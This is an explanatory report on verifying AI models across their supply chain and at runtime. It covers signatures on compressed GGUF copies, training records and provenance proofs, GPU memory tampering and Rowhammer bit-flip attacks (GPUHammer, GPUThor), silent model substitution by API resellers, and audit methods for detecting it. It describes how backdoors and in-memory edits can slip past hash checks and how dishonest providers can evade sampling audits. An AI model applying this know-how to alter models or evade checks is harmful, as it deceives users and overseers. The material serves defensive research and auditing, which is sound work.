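Signing a model's files helps only if the signatures are checked, and few systems currently check them automatically. Kliukovkin (2026) reports in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that operators still have to set up the check themselves when they deploy a model. He works on KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models. KServe typically downloads the model each time it starts another copy, and it doesn't verify files from ordinary cloud storage or a hub. The software company Red Hat distributes a tool that adds a signature check, but only for the workloads an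 operator selects. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, and its developers are reviewing the proposal.

Checking a file's hash can take so little extra time that speed is a poor reason to skip it. In Kliukovkin's measurements, calculating the hash during the download added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time, while reading the whole file again afterwards added up to 53 per cent.

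Kliukovkin also proposes a simpler check that doesn't need the maker's cooperation. The agency records the hashes of the files it tested and refuses to load anything else. Unit 42 recommends requesting a specific version of a model instead of the latest one, and keeping a copy in storage the organisation controls. A recorded hash protects against any later change, including one made through a reused account name or a break-in at the hub. It doesn't show that the files were genuine when the agency first downloaded them, so the maker's signature is still useful.

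Either way, the check happens before the model starts. The files on the server's disk can change afterwards, and so can the copy in its memory.

### What a valid signature leaves open

The manifest can cover the chat template only if the maker signs the whole release and the user runs that release. Fogel and colleagues point out that GGUF files generally reach users unsigned. Most GGUF files are compressed copies made after the original release.

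Compressing a model rounds its weights, so the compressed file has a completely different hash and the maker's signature cannot match it. The volunteer who made the compressed copy could sign it, but that signature would show only who made the copy. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a volunteer who had added a backdoor could produce an equally valid signature.

Someone else could check the volunteer's work by compressing the signed original in the same way and comparing hashes. Software developers already do something similar. Automated tests for Debian, a free operating system, build its packages twice under different conditions, and more than 96 per cent of the packages in a recent release come out identical.

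Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a model file. For 148 of these, the original weights and any data used to guide the compression were available. But none of the 198 recorded everything a checker would need, because none described the environment in which the volunteer made the copy, such as the processor and the compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run). The GGUF format has no field for this information.

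The researchers then tried to recreate files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common compressed format. They worked out two missing details: a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, how strongly the volunteer had compressed each part. With these, seven of eight files matched exactly on standard PC processors and five of eight on Arm processors. The main obstacle is therefore missing records, which would be easy to fix. One compiler setting made the results identical on every platform they tested, while making the model only 0.06 per cent worse on a standard measure of prediction.

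Accepting a near match would be risky because an attacker could hide changes among the slight differences that can exist between genuine copies. In Liu and Tsai's tests, randomly placed changes to as much as 0.2 per cent of the weights, about ten times the share that the *BADENGRAM* backdoor altered, could go undetected. A carefully targeted change evaded their statistical test altogether.

Even an exact match with the original doesn't protect users if the original is the source of the problem. Some models misbehave only after they are compressed, as in the experiments that Smith and Ingram cite. An honest volunteer who compressed such a model would produce the harmful version, and everyone who repeated the compression would get the same file. The agency could avoid depending on volunteers by downloading the signed original and compressing it itself. It would then need to test the compressed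 version, because the public would use that version.

Signatures also fail if someone steals the private key, because the thief can sign an altered model and it will pass every check. The maker can withdraw the certificate once it discovers the theft, but this protects only users whose software looks for withdrawn certificates. Sigstore's short-lived certificates reduce the risk because there is no permanent key to steal. A thief could still take over the signer's account, though the maker might notice the forged signatures in the public log.

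An attacker could also supply an old release in place of the current one. If the maker replaced a model because of a serious flaw, the flawed version still has a valid signature. Nor will checking the signature detect a backdoor that the maker planted before signing, because the check only confirms that the files have not changed since then.

### Bills of materials and signed training records

To learn what went into a model before its maker signed it, the agency needs a record of how the maker produced it. Hugging Face asks makers to describe their models on a page called a model card, but nobody has to verify what they write. An AI bill of materials lists a model's data, code and other components in a standard form that software can read. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for listing the components of ordinary software, now have fields for AI.

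An AI system's bill of materials can be very long. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that could together make up a complete AI system. These projects rely on 11,508 further software packages and contain roughly 392 million lines of code. In early 2026, attackers published a backdoored version of LiteLLM, which connects applications to AI models. The backdoored version stole cloud passwords and other credentials. An agency with a complete bill of materials could have quickly checked whether it was using that version.

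Few organisations produce AI bills of materials. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to low awareness, immature tools, competing formats and the work of keeping the lists up to date. It cites a survey in which only about half the respondents knew about bills of materials even for ordinary software.

A bill of materials can also be false. A maker who writes the list after training can leave out a dataset, and a signature then proves only who made the incomplete list. *AIBoMGen* proposes having a separate service train the model and write the record. A developer submits the data, a starting model and the settings. The service trains the model, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs the result. In the paper's own tests, the system detected unauthorised changes to any of these files, and producing the record added almost nothing to the training time.

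The service doesn't let developers run their own code, because that code could falsify the record. The prototype can therefore train only a few simple types of model on tables and images, and is far from able to train a chatbot. Everyone must also trust the service's operator. The team suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

Other projects rely on hardware. Atlas records training inside a protected area of an Intel processor. AICert, which Mithril Security developed after PoisonGPT, uses a security chip to link a model to its settings and the hashes of its data. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that such systems need special equipment and depend on its protection being nearly perfect, although researchers have repeatedly found ways around it.

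An accurate record doesn't make the data safe, because if somebody has poisoned a dataset, the record will contain the correct hash of the poisoned version. But when somebody discovers the poison, investigators can use the record to identify every model trained on that dataset.

### Proving what a model learned from

In practice, repeating a model's training would almost certainly produce different weights, even if the maker and the person checking were both honest. A mismatch between the two models' hashes therefore wouldn't show that the training record was false.

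One cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which numbers are added. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. Large training runs divide the work among thousands of processors, and the order in which their results are added can vary from run to run. Each tiny difference affects the next adjustment to the weights, so the differences grow.

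For this reason, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, nobody can tell from a trained model's hash whether the maker followed its stated procedure. Compression is much easier to repeat than training because it is a short calculation that can give the same result every time.

Some researchers have proposed checking only parts of the training. The developer commits in advance to the data, its order and the random numbers training will use, then regularly saves a copy of the weights during training. An inspector repeats some of the stretches between saved copies and checks that each ends close to the developer's next copy. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, adds a test that needs less computation. For a short time after training on a piece of text, a model predicts that text unusually well, so an inspector can examine a saved copy for signs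 that it had recently trained on the data the developer declared.

The inspector needs access to the data, the saved copies and similar hardware. How much of the training the inspector must repeat depends on how much of it might be dishonest. Suppose a developer divides the training into 1,000 equal stretches and cheats in ten of them. An inspector who picks stretches at random must repeat about 260 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the ten, which takes roughly a quarter of the computation used in the original training. If the developer cheats in only one stretch, the inspector must repeat 950 for the same chance. Liu and Tsai derive the same relationship for spot checks on compressed files.

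This is a serious weakness, because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor, and a dishonest developer could put them all in one stretch of training. The inspector would also have to distinguish their effect from the small differences that arise when honest training is repeated. Partial checks are therefore better at confirming broad facts about a training run, such as how much computing it used and which large datasets went into it.

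In principle, a developer can use cryptography to prove that it carried out every training step on the committed data, and the inspector can verify the proof without repeating the training or seeing the data. But producing the proof is slow. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step, using 16 images, for an image model with 10 million weights. Verifying the proof took 130 milliseconds. The smallest language model in the study by Souly and colleagues had 60 times as many weights, and training a model takes many thousands of steps, so this method is still far too slow for a large chatbot.

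### Moving to new signatures

All these records and manifests depend on digital signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms when they disclosed cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026, so an agency can't tell whether it needs to replace the signatures on its models. The natural replacements are NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers and which the two companies described as unaffected.

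Two of those standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which NIST published in 2024, are for signatures. SLH-DSA is built entirely from hash functions, and some versions use SHA-256. If SLH-DSA is unaffected, the file hashes in existing manifests are probably sound too, and only the signatures on the manifests would need replacing.

The new signatures are larger. Those from a common version of ML-DSA are 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a widely used older scheme. This can be a nuisance for websites, which send signatures constantly, but it makes no practical difference to a model of many gigabytes.

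Most of the work is in changing the systems that create, distribute and check signatures. Makers have to create new keys and distribute new certificates. Sigstore would have to replace the signatures it uses for its certificates and its public log. Users need software that can check the new signatures and that rejects the old ones after a certain date. Otherwise an attacker who could forge an old signature could still pass off altered files as the maker's.

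Makers also need to sign their existing models again while people can still trust the old signatures. Someone who later learned to forge an old signature could put it on an altered model and claim that the model was years old. A public log that recorded the genuine signature at the time would help expose the forgery. Models whose makers have gone out of business or lost interest are harder to protect, because nobody has the authority to sign them again. An agency that still depends on such a model can check the old signature now, record the hashes, and sign that record with its own new key.

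## Can a model be changed while it is running?

After the benefits agency checks its model's signature and starts the server, the software copies the weights from disk into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the calculation. The model produces every answer from this copy, which may stay in memory for weeks. If somebody changed the copy, the files on disk would stay the same, so their hash would still match.

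Encryption can't fully close this gap. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference that the calculations need direct access to the values of the weights. The unencrypted weights therefore have to be somewhere in the machine, along with the system prompt and the woman's question about her $200.

### What else can write to that memory?

The operating system decides which parts of memory each program may use, and its core, the kernel, can override those limits. A driver passes data to the GPU. Firmware, the software built into individual components, starts before the operating system. Many servers also have a management processor, a small separate computer that lets administrators repair the machine remotely. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory directly.

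The security company Eclypsium covered this whole hierarchy in a report published on 29 October 2026. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) identifies the easiest target as the host, the computer that contains the GPU, with its operating system and drivers. *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the report's term "integrity gap" for the gap between the verified files and the state that produces the answers.

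An attacker may not need the kernel. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a laboratory attack in which a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory to corrupt its answers. The attack used the same editing method as Mithril Security's PoisonGPT, but in memory, so a hash of the model's file would not reveal the edit. A poisoned software component, like the fake PyTorch package of 2022, could carry such a module. Stojaczyk and Tinoco, whose company Stealthium sells a tool that monitors the GPU, argue that most security tools miss the attack because they monitor the main processor and not the GPU.

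### The Eclypsium demonstration

Eclypsium worked with NVIDIA on the demonstration, which used NVIDIA equipment. Eclypsium's own announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), describes the aim as showing how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without detection by traditional security controls. The demonstration concerns what an intruder can do after breaking in, so the attacker already controls "a sufficiently privileged component" and alters the model after the usual checks have finished.

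*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, by the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), describes two examples that the researchers gave. In one, they remotely altered a model's weights and raised the probability it assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

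The paper reports that the Taiwan estimate rose but not by how much, and a rise from 10 to 12 per cent would be much less impressive than one from 10 to 60. Two examples also can't show how often an attacker would get the answer they wanted. They do show that edits can be more precise than the one that made Grok talk about South Africa in replies about baseball. An analyst who saw a somewhat high estimate, or a patient who got calm advice, would have little reason to suspect tampering.

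Lyngaas (2026) reports in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* that Eclypsium gave the research to CNN before publication. The company also briefed the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian federal networks. Eclypsium warned that states, including China, Russia and the United States, could use these methods against chosen users. Lyngaas presents this as a possibility, not as something that has happened.

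Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, according to 何. An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory access protections effectively block this kind of attack. Eclypsium maintains that the problem also applies to non-NVIDIA hardware and code.

Both companies have a commercial interest in this threat. Eclypsium sells a platform that checks AI servers and GPUs for this kind of compromise, and Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups. NVIDIA sells the hardware and has just launched a security platform meant to guard against hardware attacks.

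The demonstration and NVIDIA's reply can both be right, because a protection works only where it is switched on. For example, the IOMMU limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU or other device can reach, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on GPU memory, notes that Ubuntu, a popular server operating system, commonly leaves it off by default. NVIDIA also offers trusted execution environments, although its *Trust & Threat Model* says they do not cover side channels, physical attacks or vulnerable inference code inside the protected area.

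### Changing memory without permission

An intruder who controls the kernel has permission to write to any part of the machine's memory. Rowhammer is a way to change memory without that permission.

A memory chip stores each binary digit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read any cell, the chip has to open its whole row, which makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak a little charge. This normally does no harm because the chip regularly refreshes the charge in every row. But if a program opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a neighbouring cell can leak enough for its stored digit to flip. The program has accessed only its own memory, so the operating system detects no violation.

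Researchers discovered the effect in computers' main memory more than a decade ago. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA A6000, which is popular in workstations and available from cloud companies. The card refreshes its memory about every 22 milliseconds, and flipping even the most sensitive cell required opening a nearby row about 12,300 times within that period.

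The A6000 also has a defence. It seems to track up to 16 frequently opened rows in each bank, or section, of a memory chip and refresh their neighbours early. The researchers overwhelmed this defence by opening 17 or more rows in turn, most of them decoys. This takes at least 209,000 openings per refresh period, but a simple program could manage only about 100,000. The researchers got close to the theoretical maximum of 500,000 by spreading the work across many parallel threads.

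A search of four memory banks, taking about 30 hours per bank, found eight bits that could be flipped. The same search found none on an A100, a server card with a different type of memory, or on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU.

### What one flip does to a weight

A flip's effect depends on which digit it changes. In the common 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and 23 hold a fraction. The value is

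± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127).

A weight of 0.5 has a positive sign, a fraction of zero and a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary, which gives 1 × 2^−1. Three possible flips have very different results:

| Bit that flips | What changes | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Plus becomes minus | −0.5 |
| Top bit of the exponent | 126 becomes 254 | 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Lowest bit of the fraction | The fraction grows by 2^−23 | 0.5 plus about 6 × 10^−8 |

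*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) gives a similar example, in which flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 1.5 produces about 3.1 × 10^38. That appears to be a mistake. The flip would change the stored exponent from 127 to 255, a value the format reserves for special cases. The computer would then read the weight as "not a number", which would ruin a calculation just as the very large number would.

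Many models use 16-bit weights with a five-bit exponent. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary small weight by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. Lin and colleagues used GPUHammer to flip bits in five image-recognition models. Two of the four flippable bits they tested lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight, and one such flip cut a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent. The other two bits fell in the fraction and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A similar attack on 32-bit models did little damage because they found no flippable bit that lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

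The attack flipped bits in a physical GPU and required no knowledge of the model's weights. The attacker did need to know how the victim's software requests memory and to run programs on the same GPU, which is possible where cloud customers take turns on one card. The attacker first reserved memory and found a bit in it that could be flipped, then released that block just before the victim's program requested memory. Each attempt placed a different weight at that location, and eight attempts were enough to destroy nearly all of the models' accuracy on average.

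### From flipped bits to control of the machine

GPUHammer worked only with error correction switched off, which Lin and colleagues describe as the default on systems with this type of card. Error correction stores check digits with the data so the card can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. On the A6000, it slowed AI software by 3 to 10 per cent and took up about 6.5 per cent of the memory. NVIDIA recommended switching it on.

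Later attackers targeted the GPU's page tables, which record what physical memory each program may use. If a bit flip changes the right entry, a program can reach other users' memory and eventually the host's memory. Three attacks, called GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, gave an ordinary user's program full control of the machine this way. Error correction was still enough to stop all three.

GPUThor, which the Toronto group behind GPUHammer presented in November 2026, gets past it. Earlier attacks opened the decoy rows as often as the rows next to the target. Lin and colleagues concentrated on the adjacent rows, opening each up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had. With error correction off, they got 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte across four types of card, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. On the most vulnerable card, about one bit in 23,000 could flip.

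With so many bit flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes, which is more than the error correction can repair. On an A6000 with error correction on, the researchers caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it didn't recognise as serious.

A detected error shuts down every program on the GPU, but only after about 10 milliseconds. During that time the attacker's program can still use the corrupted page table, and it needs less than one millisecond to take over the host if the IOMMU is off. One error, involving three flipped bits, went unrecognised. The card treated it as a single flip, flipped a fourth bit to correct it, and kept running. That gave the attacker full control even with the IOMMU on. The preparation took about four days and the attack itself less than two minutes.

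The attacker in this experiment was an ordinary user who could run programs on the card for days. Such a user could also crash the card repeatedly. The researchers crashed it about once an hour, which they estimate would put a cloud machine out of service for 5.5 hours a day.

For a public information system, taking over the host is more worrying than damaging a few weights. An attacker who controls the host has the access that Eclypsium's demonstration started with, and can rewrite any weight or the system prompt without using Rowhammer.

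### Wrecking a model or steering it

Ruining a model by flipping bits is fairly easy, because a flip in any of a great many weights can do it. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier simulation, *Terminal Brain Damage*, in which almost half of a model's weights were vulnerable to a single damaging flip. But a benefits chatbot that produced nonsense would go out of service within hours, and few people would believe what it wrote in the meantime. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* describes a destructive attack that traps a model in an endless loop of text. It targets models that divide their work among many specialised parts, and changes the layers that choose between those parts, which the attacker has to study first.

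An attacker has to flip particular bits to change a chosen answer and leave the rest alone. *TFL* (2026) describes such an attack on language models that uses at most 50 flips, and its main results come from changing only the last layer. The researchers set up Rowhammer on a real test machine, mapped its memory, and found about 5.5 million bits they could flip, roughly half from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0. The attacker works out which weights to change, moves them to places in memory where the right bits can flip, and hammers the neighbouring rows. This requires detailed knowledge of the model, a map of that particular machine's memory, and some influence over where the weights are stored.

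The map matters because most memory cells don't flip at all, and those that do usually flip in only one direction. A simulation can change any bit, so it tends to overstate what an attacker could do on a real machine. GPUHammer's eight bit flips were too few for an attack that needs 50 specific ones. GPUThor's rates come close to the highest reported for main memory, about 550,000 flips per gigabyte, so a targeted attack on a GPU now looks less far-fetched. Neither GPU study tried to steer a language model's answers.

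Other papers describe attacks that need fewer bit flips or less knowledge of the model. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) argues that flipping a single bit can corrupt a language model's output. The attacker gains remote access to the victim's machine, runs a program there, and hammers bits already known to be vulnerable. The attack mainly targets compressed models in the GGUF format, which small organisations often use. *Invisible Hands* (2025) proposes a way to steer a model without knowing its weights, its training data or how each weight affects the output. If this works broadly, keeping a model's weights secret would protect it less than it seems to, though the attacker would still have to flip bits in the machine that runs it.

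*Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends the idea to models that carry out tasks in several stages. An attacker could interfere with an intermediate step as well as the final answer. For instance, an AI research assistant might choose the wrong source and then summarise it accurately.

### Large providers and small servers

Rowhammer is a poor way to attack a large AI provider. Its most powerful GPUs generally use high-bandwidth memory, a stacked design in which neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor produced any flips. This memory may still be vulnerable. Lin and colleagues note that built-in error correction may hide single flips, and that other researchers have flipped bits in an older version with special test equipment. But someone typing questions into a chatbot can't run a hammering program on its GPU. If the model is closed, an outsider also doesn't know which bits to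 change. And the provider runs many copies of the model, so corrupting one would affect only the conversations that copy handled.

An attack like Eclypsium's is more plausible there, because an insider or a state that had broken into the provider's management systems could have the access it requires. The same access might let them alter many copies of the model at once, or only those on the machines that serve one customer. They would have to stay hidden from a well-funded security team, and reloading the model from verified files would erase the change. But the edit takes less than a minute, so an intruder who still had access could repeat it.

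A small server is more exposed to Rowhammer. It may well have the type of workstation card that the Toronto researchers attacked, and if it runs an open-weight model, the attacker can download the same model and study it. The attacker also has only one copy to corrupt.

The risk is greatest if the benefits agency rents time on a GPU that other customers also use, because one of them could run the hammering program. The agency may also be unable to turn on error correction. Lin and colleagues rented three of their four types of card from a cloud company that didn't offer that option, and one of those three, the A5000, was the most vulnerable of the four.

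If the agency owns the server and nobody else can run programs on it, an attacker has to break in some other way before using Rowhammer. Once inside, the attacker can often edit the system prompt, which is far easier than spending days mapping a memory chip. Rowhammer would be useful mainly to an intruder who had only a limited account and wanted full control.

The agency can take several inexpensive precautions. It can insist on its own GPU, or on a setting that gives each customer separate memory channels, because GPUHammer can attack another customer's data only when the attacker's and victim's data are in the same memory bank. It can also turn on the IOMMU and error correction, which still stops most bit flips, and watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors. However, Lin and colleagues warn that the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrections.

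The agency could also periodically recalculate the hash of the weights in memory. This would catch a stray bit flip or a clumsy edit, but an intruder who controls the machine can make the hashing program report the expected hash.

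## How can anyone check the model that is actually answering?

The woman with the $200 sees only the words on her screen, and her agency may not see much more. Unless the agency runs its own server, its software sends her question over a network connection called an API to a company that runs the model, and gets text back. The company might be running the model the agency tested, a compressed copy of it, a cheaper model, or one that an intruder altered that morning.

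Researchers call it model substitution when a provider serves a different model from the one it promised the customer. The usual motive is to save money, because large models are expensive to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that replaces a Llama model of 405 billion weights with one of 70 billion. A provider might also switch models only when demand is high. Model signing doesn't help the customer detect a switch, because the customer never receives the model's files.

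### How often do providers serve something else?

For *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, through which nine companies sold access to four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint is one provider's connection to one model. At 11 endpoints, the answers differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. Some differed more than if the provider had switched to another model. Compression, a hidden watermark in the text or a wrong setting could have the same effect, so the results don't prove that anyone cheated.

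Unofficial resellers seem to be worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini to people who find the official service too expensive or can't get it in their country. It found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. It also tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with a fingerprinting tool, which sends chosen questions and compares the replies with those of known models. Eleven matched the wrong model. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84 per cent of the questions right through Google's own API and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

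The collapse on the medical exam is hard to explain innocently, but the count of 11 mismatches is less certain. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was running, the fingerprinting tool wrongly flagged 3 per cent of endpoints running the advertised model and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. In four of the 11 mismatches, the tool pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, which a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to supply. These resellers also aren't typical suppliers, since individuals who don't clearly identify themselves run 15 of the 17.

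Among mainstream providers, silent changes may be more common than outright substitution. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tracked 189 endpoints at ten providers with hourly requests for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three affected open-weight models, and none of OpenAI's 19 endpoints appeared to change. When the researchers asked some of the providers about the changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

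Some mismatches are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A customer who detects a mismatch therefore still has to find out what caused it.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one partly at random. Two unaltered copies of a model can therefore answer the same question differently, so an auditor has to compare patterns across many answers.

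Gao and colleagues send the same prompts to the API and to a copy of the model that they run themselves. They line up pairs of answers and count the positions where the tokens match. If answers from different sources match at fewer positions than answers from the same source, the two models probably differ. In simulations with about ten answers to each prompt, the test typically detected an alteration 77 per cent of the time. Each audit of a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar.

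A dishonest provider can make checking much harder. Cai and colleagues found that when a compressed copy supplied a fifth of the answers, the same kind of test did no better than chance. Programs trained to tell a compressed model's writing from the original's were right only about half the time. Asking the model what it is doesn't work either, because a system prompt can tell it to give another model's name. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

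Honest providers can fail these tests too. Many add a system prompt or adjust how the software picks tokens, and they rarely document it. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that such prompts cause honest providers to fail tests based on the model's text. It instead compares which software tools the model uses in set situations.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes another way to allow for honest differences. The auditor runs the promised model locally and calculates how unlikely each answer from the API is under that model. A provider's settings tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less likely, so the auditor first corrects for any shift across the whole batch. A different model produces individual answers that are still unlikely after the correction, and the auditor counts those.

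At 26 real endpoints presumed to be honest, this method raised a false alarm in at most 6.9 per cent of audits. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents in API charges, it usually detected a provider that used a substitute model for a tenth of its answers. When the provider substituted a twentieth, the typical detection rate was only about 55 per cent. Detection also depended on which model was substituted. In one test, the method almost never detected that the previous release of the same model was supplying a tenth of the answers.

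All these comparisons need a reference. An auditor can download Llama to use as one, but can't do the same with Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights. A customer who buys Claude through a reseller can instead compare its answers with those from Anthropic's own service, and one who buys directly from Anthropic can compare the model with its own past behaviour.

Chauvin and colleagues make that comparison by sending a single letter, "x", and recording the probabilities that the API reports for the first token of the reply. In laboratory tests, these probabilities shifted detectably after a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, report probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the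 text of the replies. It uses inputs for which the model is almost equally likely to give different outputs, so that a slight change in the model noticeably changes how often each output appears.

A monitor of this kind can't distinguish a change of graphics card from a change of model, or identify who made the change. If the tampering happened before the monitoring began, the altered model becomes the baseline.

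### Why rare changes escape

Suppose someone has altered a share q of a model's answers, and a test recognises an altered answer with probability p. One randomly chosen answer then exposes the tampering with probability qp. If the auditor checks n answers independently, the chance that every check misses it is

(1 − qp)^n.

An auditor might check 100 answers with a test that recognises 80 per cent of altered ones. If 5 per cent of all answers are altered, the chance that the auditor detects none is 0.96^100, or about 2 per cent. If one answer in 10,000 is altered, the chance is 0.99992^100, or about 99 per cent.

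To have a 95 per cent chance of catching the rarer change, the auditor would need about 37,400 answers. The test would detect about three altered answers among them. If it also wrongly flagged one unaltered answer in 1,000, it would raise about 37 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate all 40 flagged answers.

Sampling works much better against a provider that is cutting costs than against someone who wants to mislead people about one benefit rule or one candidate. The provider has to swap many answers to save much money, while the person spreading false information needs to change very few.

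An auditor is more likely to detect tampering if they can guess which subject it affects. If the altered model gives false answers to half of all questions about cash gifts, an auditor who asks five such questions has only about a 3 per cent chance of missing it. But if the tampering affects only one customer's account, an auditor testing from another account cannot detect it, however many questions they ask.

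### Recalculating answers that people received

An auditor can avoid that problem by checking answers that real users have already received. The provider records the model's full input and its reply each time, and a separate machine with verified weights recalculates a random sample. Because the auditor chooses the sample afterwards, an intruder on the machine that produced the answers can't know which ones will be checked.

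Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a system that checks a model's output, mainly to stop an intruder from smuggling the model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in ordinary replies. The same checks would flag other departures from the model's normal behaviour, including altered answers.

The two machines won't agree exactly, even if both run the same model. As in training, rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. A server processes many users' questions together, and the size of the group can affect how the GPU divides up its sums. The woman's answer can therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are asking questions. Using a different type of GPU adds further differences.

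These tiny differences can determine which token ranks first when two are almost tied, and every later token depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking its most probable token, and produced 80 different texts. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that when the hardware or settings changed, the outputs of models that reason at length diverged within about 100 tokens on almost every problem.

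Karvonen and colleagues deal with this in two ways. First, the checking machine runs the recorded answer through the model instead of writing its own. At each position, it works out which token it would have chosen given the recorded text so far, so an early difference can't change the text that later tokens are checked against. The machine can also process the whole answer at once, which is typically three to five times faster than writing it.

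Second, both machines use the same seed, the number from which the software generates its "random" choices. With a shared seed, untampered machines agreed on more than 98 per cent of tokens. Where they disagree, the scores of the competing tokens should be close. If the checking machine's top-scoring token scores 10.02, rounding could plausibly explain a recorded token that scores 10.01, but not one that scores 4.

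With this method, the researchers could almost perfectly identify a model whose weights had been compressed to four bits from 300 tokens of its output. Detecting subtler compression took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. For one model, though, switching to another legitimate program for running it changed the results about as much as the subtler compression did, so someone has to decide which differences are acceptable.

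The method should be even better at catching a false statement about a benefit rule, because the approved model would likely have assigned a much higher probability to a different word at the point where the answer goes wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a year, an attacker changes 100 of them, and the check detects every altered answer it examines. Recalculating 1 per cent of the answers would leave about a 37 per cent chance of missing the attack, while recalculating 5 per cent would leave less than a 1 per cent chance. Recalculating 5 per cent is practical for a large service because checking an answer takes less computing than writing it.

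However, the checking machine starts from the recorded input, so if someone has rewritten the system prompt or the agency's handbook, it will reproduce the false answer. An auditor also has to compare the recorded prompt and documents with approved versions. The check would not detect a backdoor in the approved weights either, because both machines would have it.

Anyone can check an open-weight model's answers by recalculating them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a customer can do this today, without the provider's help, by asking for the most probable token every time. For a closed model, the provider has to check the answers or give an auditor access to the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that customers recalculate selected parts of the computation inside protected hardware.

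If machines could be made to agree exactly, a tamperer couldn't conceal changes within a margin of error. Two popular programs for running models have modes meant to achieve this, but Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found mismatches in both when they tested a small Gemma model. Their own program, Vosti, gave identical numbers in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved mathematically that changes in workload don't affect its results. It is slower than the popular programs' ordinary modes, and the guarantee holds only for a fixed set-up, so an auditor would need the same kind of hardware as the provider.

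### Proving a calculation without repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing private inputs, such as a closed model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights. After answering a question, it produces a proof that those weights turned the customer's input into the output. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work so that a provider can prove all of a model's layers in parallel, with a proof of a few kilobytes for each layer.

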